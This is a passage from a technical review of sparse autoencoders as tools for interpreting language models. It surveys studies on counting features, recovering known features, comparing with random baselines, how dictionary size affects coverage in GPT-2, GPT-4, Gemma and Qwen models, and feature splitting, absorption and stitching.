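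Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to ideal solutions that a real SAE may not reach. Still, among about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2, none violated the conditions on data like the SAE's training data. Nested pairs did appear when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French text and to computer code. A dictionary trained with this penalty will therefore tend to lack latents for general types whether or not the network represents those types, so their absence is weak evidence about the network.

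## Controlled experiments with known features and random baselines

The theorems rest on premises that may fail in practice, so researchers also test the method itself. They can generate activations from features they chose and check whether an SAE finds those features. They can also compare a normal SAE with a baseline, such as an SAE whose directions stay random or one trained on a network with random weights. If a method misses known features or scores no better than the baseline, the number of latents it produces is poor evidence of how many kinds of thing a real model represents.

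### Counting features in a small network

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, wanted a count that doesn't simply repeat the dictionary size. They add up each latent's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent *i* a share *p<sub>i</sub>*. The effective number of features is then

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

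If 50 latents have equal shares, *F* is 50. If one latent has 90% of the total and the other 49 split the rest equally, *F* is about 2. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents fired, but the paper's text gives an effective number of 5,600 (a figure caption puts the peak at 10,000). Because *F* weights latents by use, a type that rarely comes up adds almost nothing to it, so *F* is closer to a measure of how concentrated the activity is than to a count of entity types.

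To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into five neurons. The effective number calculated from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the networks' weights.

They then tested whether the effective number of features levels off as the dictionary grows. Their network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three *sparse parity* tasks. In each task, it had to report whether an odd or even number of four particular input bits were 1, which limits how many meaningful features it could have. The dictionaries had from 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to 16 times the number of neurons. The effective number levelled off with a penalty of 0.1 or more, but kept rising across the whole range with a penalty of 0.01. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

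Bereska and colleagues attribute the growth to feature splitting, which the penalty on total latent strength restrains. In these SAEs, each latent uses the same weights to encode and reconstruct the activation. A latent of length 1 activates at *z* for a feature of strength *z* and reconstructs it exactly. If *n* identical latents of length 1/√*n* replace it, each activates at *z*/√*n*. Together they give the same reconstruction, but their total strength is √*n* × *z*. Four copies double the penalty while raising the effective number of features from one to four. Splitting lowers the training loss if the copies diverge and fit slightly different inputs well enough to outweigh the extra penalty. Cutting the penalty coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces that extra penalty to one-tenth, so the dictionary can fill up with finer distinctions.

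The plateau would be better evidence of a true number if researchers could choose the penalty strength without looking at the plateau. For sparse parity, they can tell from the task which counts are absurd, but they have no such check for a language model. They also can't reuse a penalty strength that worked on another network, because doubling the scale of the activations quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty.

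Bereska and colleagues trust comparisons made with one fixed set-up more than absolute counts. In one, they followed a network as it learned addition modulo 53. The network first memorised its training examples, and its effective number of features fell sharply when it later began to generalise. This suggests that a network can move to a more compact set of features when it learns a rule, at least in arithmetic.

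### Recovering known features

A stable count doesn't show that the right things were counted. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features when some of them are nested, as "dog" is within "animal". The experiment follows a design from a research agenda by Lionel Levine and uses 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In a chosen share of the pairs, one feature is a parent that appears on one input in 32, and the other is a child that appears only with its parent, on one input in 1,024. For such a pair, theory predicts that the ideal dictionary has one latent for the parent and another for the parent and child combined.

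The full design has 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. Plascencia ran ten of them under the exact protocol, with 20 random starts each. A fit counted as a full recovery if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 (an angle of at most about 18°).

None of the 200 fits recovered the full set, and none produced the predicted merged latents. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent occurred. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect, with an average squared error of at most about a thousandth of the average input's squared length. The median cosine between a feature and its closest latent was 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the settings. Random directions would score roughly a third, so the SAEs had learned something about the features but recovered few of them. The share of nested pairs made little difference. Doubling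 the dictionary to 512 latents helped more, but only 3.6% of features had a match.

Plascencia doubled the training time for one combination and got the same result. A further 3,300 fits with a faster optimiser covered all 165 combinations, again without a full recovery. A third of those fits could not have succeeded, because they had only 128 latents for 256 features.

The number of active latents helps explain the good reconstructions. On average, no more than eight true features were present, but between 75 and 123 latents were active, counting even very weak ones. Since 64 independent directions are enough to describe any point in 64 dimensions, an SAE with this many active latents can reconstruct the data well even if few of them match the true features. In practice, a researcher would notice that so many latents were active. Plascencia also tested only plain SAEs with a penalty on strength,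 and only one random set of feature directions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered features poorly even when given the correct number of active features. They generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present on each input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. The researchers compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, while the other three let the number vary.

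When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues then varied the features' frequencies over more than four orders of magnitude, which is closer to the frequencies in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

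The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which fits the recovery principle's prediction that a limited dictionary learns common atoms first. In this frequency distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. A short list of features can therefore cover most occurrences in the data and still omit most of the features.

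A score of 0.71 isn't high for data without noise, since the true features would allow a score of 1. The shortfall therefore shows that the SAEs missed something. For a real network, the best attainable score is unknown, so SAEs with a similar score could have missed many features or almost none.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which features are correlated. A TopK SAE with a target of 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with a target of 100 both explained about 0.89 of the variance. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE.

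SAEs sometimes succeed on easier problems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a range of penalties at which ordinary SAEs with enough latents recovered the features of a toy dataset almost perfectly. The failures on synthetic data therefore show that recovery depends on the SAE's design and settings, and that reconstruction scores are an unreliable way to choose them.

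### Better inference and learning

Some errors arise because most SAEs decide in a single pass which latents are active. Suppose the directions of features *A* and *B* have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The projection onto *B*'s direction is then 0.6 both for an input that contains only *A* at strength 1 and for an input that contains only *B* at strength 0.6. A latent for *B* that uses only this projection can't distinguish the two inputs, although the projection onto *A*'s direction would help.

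Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove a more general version of this limitation. If features are randomly on or off and their directions partly overlap, no single projection followed by a fixed function gives the exact probability that a feature is present. Their method, BeFOND, estimates these probabilities over repeated steps instead of using an encoder. In these steps, each active feature reduces the evidence for others that overlap with it, which is called *explaining away*. For example, wet grass suggests that a sprinkler was on, but less strongly if the roof is also wet, because rain would explain both.

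BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's updates to compensate for differences in how often features appear. In ordinary training, a feature that appears a thousand times less often than another gets updates that are, on average, a thousand times smaller for the same error. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, rescaling lets the dictionary learn rare and common features at the same rate.

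On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered feature directions better than the other methods, and its advantage grew as the features overlapped more. With 16,384 latents for 16,384 features, it was also best at detecting the rarest quarter of the features.

BeFOND's gains on a real model were smaller for detecting concepts than for editing them. Vafaii and colleagues used activations from the small model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 524,288 latents. Classifiers that used a single BeFOND latent were 78.9% accurate, compared with 77.4% for the best SAE trained on the same amount of data. On a test of whether changing latents edits one fact without disturbing others, BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748. BeFOND matched the classification accuracy of Google's own SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens, while Google's were trained on 8 billion.

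Repeated inference doesn't explain all of this. Another method that infers features iteratively but updates its dictionary in the usual way scored 0.751 on classification and 0.685 on editing, below the ordinary SAEs. Vafaii and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which better inference on an existing dictionary didn't close the gap in recovery. They didn't test BeFOND on Plascencia's nested features, so it is unknown whether it would recover the parents and children there. If it would, some types are missing from existing dictionaries because of flaws in training that better methods can correct.

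### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the comparison with known features by a comparison with SAEs that could learn only some of what an SAE normally learns. They made three versions:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions stay random, but the encoder learns when each latent should be active.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can change but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
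- In the *frozen encoder*, the patterns that activate each latent stay random, but the directions and the activation thresholds can change.

They evaluated these versions on variance explained, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. For automated interpretability, a language model describes a latent from the passages that activate it most, and a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 other passages activate it. Sparse probing selects the latent that best separates two classes of text and measures how accurately a classifier can tell them apart using that latent. The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces selected latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", for example, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

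The main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 latents. These are the average scores over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
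| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some latents in the constrained SAEs still had quite abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and other positive traits.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that the usual measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The comparison supports the second claim better than the first. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Among the baselines, the soft-frozen decoder did best on editing and the frozen decoder did best on probing. In probing with one latent, where guessing would score 0.5, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage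 over guessing, and the soft-frozen decoder kept 72%. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that there is no difference.

Both decoder baselines also train the encoder freely, and the encoder determines whether a latent is a good detector. The frozen decoder's random directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they already contain some information about the model. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This allows a perpendicular component of up to 0.6, which can point towards a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the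 chance that any latent could reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10<sup>−315</sup>, which rules out close alignment but not partial alignment. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, variance explained fell to 0.691 and the editing score to 0.681, while the probing score fell only to 0.637.

RAVEL's editing score averages success in changing the chosen fact with success in leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained SAE. The baselines match the trained SAE there because none of the versions edits the model much better than doing nothing. In the middle layer, the soft-frozen decoder did succeed, scoring 0.728. But the test also trains a selector to choose which latents to replace, so a good score doesn't require each latent to represent one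 property.

In other comparisons, learned features differed more clearly from random baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that learned features consistently scored higher than its baselines on automated interpretability, especially in early layers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the latents of an SAE made entirely of random directions had uninterpretable effects on the model's output, even in late layers. Effects on the output may therefore be a better test than descriptions of what activates a latent.

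Some of the tests may be poor. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ran the *SAEBench* tests on snapshots of SAEs during training and found that scores on some of them got worse as training went on. A test like that would miss a real difference between trained and random dictionaries.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap and colleagues randomised the network instead of the SAE. They fitted TopK SAEs to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained networks on reconstruction and automated interpretability. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that the vectors carried no consistent information about which token was present. Interpretability scores then fell to about chance.

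The control suggests that many of these latents reflect the text more than anything the network has learned. If an activation is a sum of token features, *x = Dz*, multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*. The directions change, but the features and their strengths stay the same, so an SAE can still recover them. Real networks also have non-linear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps can preserve this structure or even make activations sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

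Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the networks with a more specific measure, the spread of each latent's strongest activations over different tokens. This spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random networks, because the latents there responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that fires only on the word "London" is easy to describe accurately, but it isn't a latent for cities. A dictionary can therefore get high interpretability scores even if it contains many words and few types.

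Results for trained and random networks aren't always similar. Bricken and colleagues found that automated interpretability clearly separated trained and random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found larger gaps in small models than in large ones. *SAEBench* compared SAEs for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs did significantly better on most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The random model's SAEs did better on a test of whether removing chosen latents harms only the intended classifier.

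*SAEBench* warns that such comparisons can mislead because the trained and random networks don't contain the same information. Linear probes on the raw activations reached 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the random one, which is high for an untrained network. An SAE for the random model may score lower because there is less information to find.

### What reconstruction can establish

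Poor reconstruction can be evidence against a proposed list of types. If every weighted sum of 300 directions leaves much of an activation unexplained, the activation contains something outside the list, which may or may not affect the model's output.

Good reconstruction is much weaker evidence for a list. In the synthetic data with unequal frequencies, even a researcher who could separate the genuine latents from the rest would count about 250 features in most of the dictionaries, when the true number was 3,200. The opposite error occurs in the sparse parity network with a weak penalty, where the count grows with the dictionary even though the task limits the number of features. A researcher can't tell which error has occurred from the reconstruction score or the number of latents.

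A latent would support a claim about a type such as "city" only if it fired on the names of many cities, including rare ones, and did so better than latents from random baselines. Changing the latent should also change the model's predictions about cities without affecting its other predictions.

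## How much coverage is lost as the dictionary shrinks

To measure how much coverage a smaller dictionary loses, researchers fit dictionaries of several sizes to the same activations and compare how well each one preserves the model's predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They trained each one with the same sparsity penalty on 300 million tokens of web text.

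Loss recovered was calculated against two baselines. One zeroes the layer, and the other replaces the activation with its average over many texts, which damages GPT-2's predictions about 30% less.

| Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Loss recovered (zero baseline) | Loss recovered (mean baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 | 0.967 |
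| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.975 | 0.963 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 | 0.937 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.942 | 0.915 |
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |

Cutting the dictionary 64-fold, from 49,152 latents to 768, lowers the loss recovered by about 6 points against the zero baseline and 9 against the mean. The unrecovered share of the loss nearly quadruples on either measure, from 2.2% to 8.5% against zero and from 3.3% to 12.4% against the mean. The squared error more than doubles.

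Almost two thirds of the drop in coverage between 49,152 latents and 768 comes from the last two halvings. Halving the largest dictionary lowers coverage by 0.2 points, while going from 1,536 latents to 768 lowers it by 2.7.

Part of that late fall occurs because the smallest dictionary also has fewer latents active at a time, 35 instead of 42, as the same penalty has a different effect at different sizes. The cleanest comparison in the table is between 49,152 and 3,072 latents, since both dictionaries average 42.4 active latents per token. This 16-fold cut lowers loss recovered from 0.978 to 0.955 and roughly doubles the unrecovered share.

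The smallest dictionary in the table is also much larger than an ordinary short list. It has as many directions as the layer has dimensions, and a smaller dictionary can't span the whole space. If the unrecovered share kept growing at the rate of the last halving, a dictionary of 300 latents would recover about 86% against the zero baseline and 79% against the mean. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the rate increased with every halving in the table. Only some of the 300 latents would represent entity types.

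GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. It contains far less knowledge than a modern model, so it presumably has fewer features to lose.

### A formula for the effect of size

OpenAI researchers had already fitted a formula to dictionaries for a much larger model. In 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported results for one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. The SAEs were of the TopK kind. With *n* latents in the dictionary and *k* active, the share of variance left unexplained followed

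$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}+e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain *n* at all, so it is a constant error that no increase in size removes. With 50 active latents the formula reduces to

$$L\approx 1.68\,n^{-0.181}+0.19$$

With an exponent of 0.181, the error falls very slowly as the dictionary grows. Doubling the dictionary removes about 12% of the first term, and halving that term takes about 46 times as many latents. Likewise, shrinking the dictionary adds fairly little error at each step. The formula gives 27% of variance unexplained for 16.8 million latents, 33% for a million, 39% for 131,072 and 48% for 16,384. A thousandfold cut therefore adds 21 percentage points to an error that was already large.

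A smaller dictionary can recover some of the lost coverage by using more latents at once. With 16,384 latents, raising the active count (*k*) from 50 to 128 lowers the unexplained share from 48% to 43%, about the same as tripling the dictionary while keeping *k* at 50. The formula only holds when *k* is small relative to the layer's width, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches that width. Still, it suggests that a short list of types would work best if each input fell under many of them.

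The constant is an estimate from the trend. Adding it substantially improved the fit, but the paper notes that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with a single active latent if it had an entry for every possible activation. So the curve seems to be heading toward 19% over the sizes people can train, whatever that remainder contains. Long lists miss this part of the activation too, so only the first term counts against shortening one.

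Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error with 32 latents active, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. The same cuts to the dictionary would therefore probably lose more coverage in a current model than the GPT-2 table shows.

For two years the evidence for the formula came from a single layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a version of it to each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs that Google had released. At the layer five sixths of the way through, the exponent was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's 0.181. It was lower in the middle layers, so extra latents helped less there.

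Zaher and colleagues could estimate a constant error at only six layers. Most of the other layers had dictionaries in two sizes, which is enough to estimate how fast the error falls but not whether it is levelling off. The amount of training also differed between sizes, so their exponents describe this collection of SAEs more than the effect of dictionary size alone.

### Newer models

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives the clearest recent comparison, testing dictionaries of different sizes on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B with the number of active latents fixed at 20. The TopK versions recovered about 96% of the loss with 65,536 latents, 95.2% with 16,384 and 93.0% with 4,096. Shrinking the dictionary 16-fold lowered recovery by about three points, much as it did in GPT-2.

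The paper also reports that putting the largest dictionary's reconstruction into the model raised the loss by 0.276, compared with 0.353 for the middle one and 0.521 for the smallest. These increases mean that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by 24%, 30% and 41%, respectively.

The design of the SAE mattered about as much as a fourfold difference in size. JumpReLU SAEs with 65,536 latents, about 19 of them active, raised the loss by 0.378. The TopK SAE raised it slightly less with a quarter as many latents. A small dictionary's poor result may therefore be due to the training method rather than the dictionary's size.

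The nominal size can also be misleading, because many latents never fire. In the largest of those JumpReLU dictionaries, only 22% fired on the evaluation text, compared with 62% in the smallest. The largest therefore had about 14,400 latents in use and the smallest about 2,500, a ratio of less than six, although the nominal ratio is 16. Some of the silent latents may respond to things the evaluation text didn't contain. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a similar effect for the larger Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Tripling the dictionary at the same active count raised the share of dead latents from 77.4% to 89.4%, so the number in use grew by only about 40%.

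Better training can keep most latents alive. The training method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* left only 7% of the latents dead in a dictionary of 16 million, compared with up to 90% without it.

More latents don't always help. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B, with the same target number of active latents. They fitted SAEs at three places in each layer. At the output of the attention step, which moves information between tokens, the larger dictionary preserved the model's predictions less consistently from layer to layer than the smaller one. They suggest that the larger dictionary split stable features into finer, less consistent pieces, but they didn't test this.

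Many of the dictionaries for newer models can't show how size alone affects coverage, because they also differ in other ways. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) offers one dictionary of about 32,000 latents with 50 active and another of about 128,000 with 100 active. If the second did better, it would be unclear whether the larger size or the higher active count was responsible.

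### Why averages hide what is missing

OpenAI's largest dictionary scored 98.2%. With its reconstruction in place, the missing 1.8% of the loss left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

Variance explained can overstate a dictionary's coverage even more. In some models, a few very large activation values put nearly all of the variance along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. One direction accounted for about 99.9% of the total variance, and the SAEs reconstructed it almost perfectly but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

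Loss recovered also gives little weight to rare properties, a related weakness that matters more for a list of types. It averages over tokens, so each property counts in proportion to how often it affects a prediction. A dictionary can fail completely on a property that comes up once in a million tokens with almost no drop in its score.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how insensitive the average can be. A dictionary of about 64,000 latents for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the loss after training on 5 million randomly chosen tokens. One trained on 500 million tokens recovered 98.9%, with nearly the same active count. The first dictionary's training data probably lacked most things that occur once in ten million tokens, so it could not learn latents for them, yet it scored only half a point lower. GPT-2's dictionaries lost less than half a point when they shrank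 from 98,304 latents to 49,152.

Leask and colleagues examined one case of this in their GPT-2 dictionaries. The dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. The smaller dictionary's squared error was 2.70 on inputs where that latent was inactive and 3.29, or 22% higher, where it was active. The larger dictionary's error was also higher where the latent was active, but only by 13%. The pattern was similar on average across the 657 latents in the larger dictionary that had no close match in the smaller one.

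In GPT-2, combinations of the 768 latents evidently made up for missing ones only in part. If they could have represented "make sure" as well as they represented other things, the error on those inputs wouldn't have been so much higher. Choosing ten latents out of even 300 gives more than 10<sup>18</sup> combinations, far more than the number of things anyone has written about, but a combination helps only if its latents add up to the right direction.

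### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues used their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet to study more systematically which concepts have their own latents. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each concept was a single word with few other common meanings, and the words ranged from very common to very rare.

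For each concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then explained what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any explanation named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. An explanation that mentioned mid-twentieth-century physicists such as Feynman wouldn't count, but it just would if it mentioned "especially" Feynman.

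Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared often in that text almost always had one, and elements that appeared rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries reached rarer concepts, and the cut-off was roughly the same in all four categories.

The cut-off, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent, was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents in each dictionary. The three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so their cut-offs were slightly below one occurrence in 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied frequency by the number of live latents, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve. Making the dictionary 32 times larger lowered the cut-off only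 about elevenfold, because 65% of the latents in the largest one were dead.

If the rule continues to hold, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents, roughly 85 times as many as their largest one had. An SAE presumably has to encounter a concept some minimum number of times to learn it, so the training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents.

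The procedure could have missed a latent because it was only the sixth most active for its concept or because its written explanation was wrong. Counting names is also crude, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's, so it isn't clear which determines what gets a latent. These problems make the exact cut-off uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain why the same relationship appeared in four categories and three dictionaries.

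The study tested whether there was a latent for a particular city, not for cities in general, so it provides less evidence about types than about their members. By the same rule, a dictionary of 300 live latents would have entries for things that occur about once in every 300 tokens. Broad types such as people, places and dates may well be that common, but hardly any individual member is. This extends the rule to a dictionary more than 3,000 times smaller than any in the study, so the figure is only a rough guide. If it is right, a very small dictionary could have latents for familiar broad types but almost none for their individual members.

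It isn't obvious how specific the types should be. Copper is a member of the type "chemical element", but it is also a type with countless samples. The same goes for animals and vegetables. A compact ontology can stop at "animal", but then it doesn't distinguish an otter from a badger. A list that makes such distinctions quickly becomes long, and many of its entries will be rare.

### Covering mentions and covering types

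Average coverage differs from coverage of types. Suppose a body of text contains a million mentions of things, which belong to 9,000 types.

| Group | Number of types | Mentions of each type | Mentions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Common | 90 | 4,000 | 360,000 |
| Uncommon | 900 | 120 | 108,000 |
| Rare | 8,000 | 4 | 32,000 |

A list of the 100 most common types covers 86% of the mentions but only 1.1% of the types. Extending it to 1,000 types raises coverage of mentions to 96.8%, but it still leaves out eight of every nine types. The synthetic data that Korznikov and colleagues used had a milder version of the same imbalance.

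The short lists look even better when measured by loss recovered. Suppose each prediction depends on one mention, and a missing type raises the loss on that prediction by 2, which cuts the probability of the correct token to about a seventh of its previous value. Using the list of 100 types then raises the average loss by 0.28, and using the list of 1,000 raises it by 0.064. The Gemma results above imply that zeroing that layer raises the loss by about 7.4. Relative to that increase, the list of 100 types recovers 96.2% of the loss and the list of 1,000 recovers 99.1%.

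The first of these scores roughly equals the score of the 65,536-latent TopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B. That dictionary may cover far more than 1% of the types the model distinguishes, but we can't tell from its score.

The example treats each type as either present or missing, but a broader type can often stand in for a rare one. A list without "lichen" might still have "plant" or "organism", which would be enough for many predictions about lichens. The loss from a missing type would then be smaller than 2, and a short list would recover even more of the total than in the example.

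Measuring coverage of types would require scoring each type separately and weighting them all equally. The list of 100 would then score 1.1%, or somewhat more with partial credit for broader headings. Which measure is better depends on what the list is for. For predicting ordinary text, rare types hardly matter and 100 entries might be enough. But an inspector checking whether a model can describe how to make a particular nerve agent needs the entry for that substance, even though removing it would barely change the loss recovered on ordinary text.

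## Whether larger dictionaries add new types or divide old ones

The extra latents in a larger dictionary can represent things the smaller one missed, such as a legal phrase or an obscure disease, or finer versions of things it already represented. The finer versions could fit under existing types, so a short list of types might still be enough if the dictionary grew only in that way. Things the smaller dictionary missed may need new types.

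### Splitting, absorption and composition

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary it split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Anyone who wants the general category can combine the two.

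*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. The general latent remains, but it stops firing on particular cases that a narrower latent now covers. Chanin and colleagues examined a latent that detects tokens beginning with "S" with an F1 of 0.81 but does not fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead. This latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general latent's. But the latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much "starts with S" to the activation as the general latent does.

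The model relies on this contribution. Setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

As in the earlier example of labradors and dogs, the sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. In a toy experiment with four features in perpendicular directions, an SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when the researchers made one feature occur only when another did. They also found it in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested.

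*Composition* merges independent features into single latents. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a dictionary with six latents for three colours and three shapes becomes one with nine latents, one for each combination. Counting the latents would suggest nine kinds of thing, but there are two types, colour and shape, with three values each.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, devised a way to separate additions from refinements. A reconstruction is a sum of contributions from individual latents, so researchers can copy a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure the change in error. The error should fall if the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and rise if the smaller dictionary already has that information, because the reconstruction will then include it twice.

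There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method first sorts the larger dictionary's latents by direction. For each one, it finds the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary. A latent counts as new if that similarity is 0.7 or less, and as overlapping if it is higher. These are the results of adding each latent of a 1,536-latent dictionary for GPT-2, one at a time, to a dictionary of 768:

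| Group | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Overlapping | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The sorting rule works well for new latents, since 96% of them lowered the error. It is less reliable for overlapping latents, because almost a third of those lowered it too. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. When Leask and colleagues repeated the test on two of Google's dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, latents above a similarity of about 0.4 were no longer useful additions, so the team used 0.4 as the threshold.

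Latents that overlap between the two dictionaries have to replace their counterparts. The researchers linked latents across the dictionaries when their similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. Nearly every swap reduced the number of active latents, but most swaps raised the error when made on their own.

Adding all 657 new latents lowered the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so the new latents account for a little over half of the improvement. The swaps together must account for the rest, even though most of them raise the error individually.

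Bussmann and Leask summarise their results as about 65% overlapping latents and 35% new ones. Much of that overlap can occur without splitting. If a dictionary doubles in size and keeps all its old latents, half of the larger dictionary will overlap with the smaller one even if no latent is divided. To tell whether dictionaries grow mainly by dividing old latents, we need to look at how the larger dictionary uses the added half. In the GPT-2 example, the larger dictionary has 768 more latents than the smaller one, and 657 of its latents are new. If every old latent kept a counterpart, only 111 of the added latents would be finer versions of old ones. Even if only 35% of the latents in a doubled dictionary were new, they would account for about 70% of the growth.

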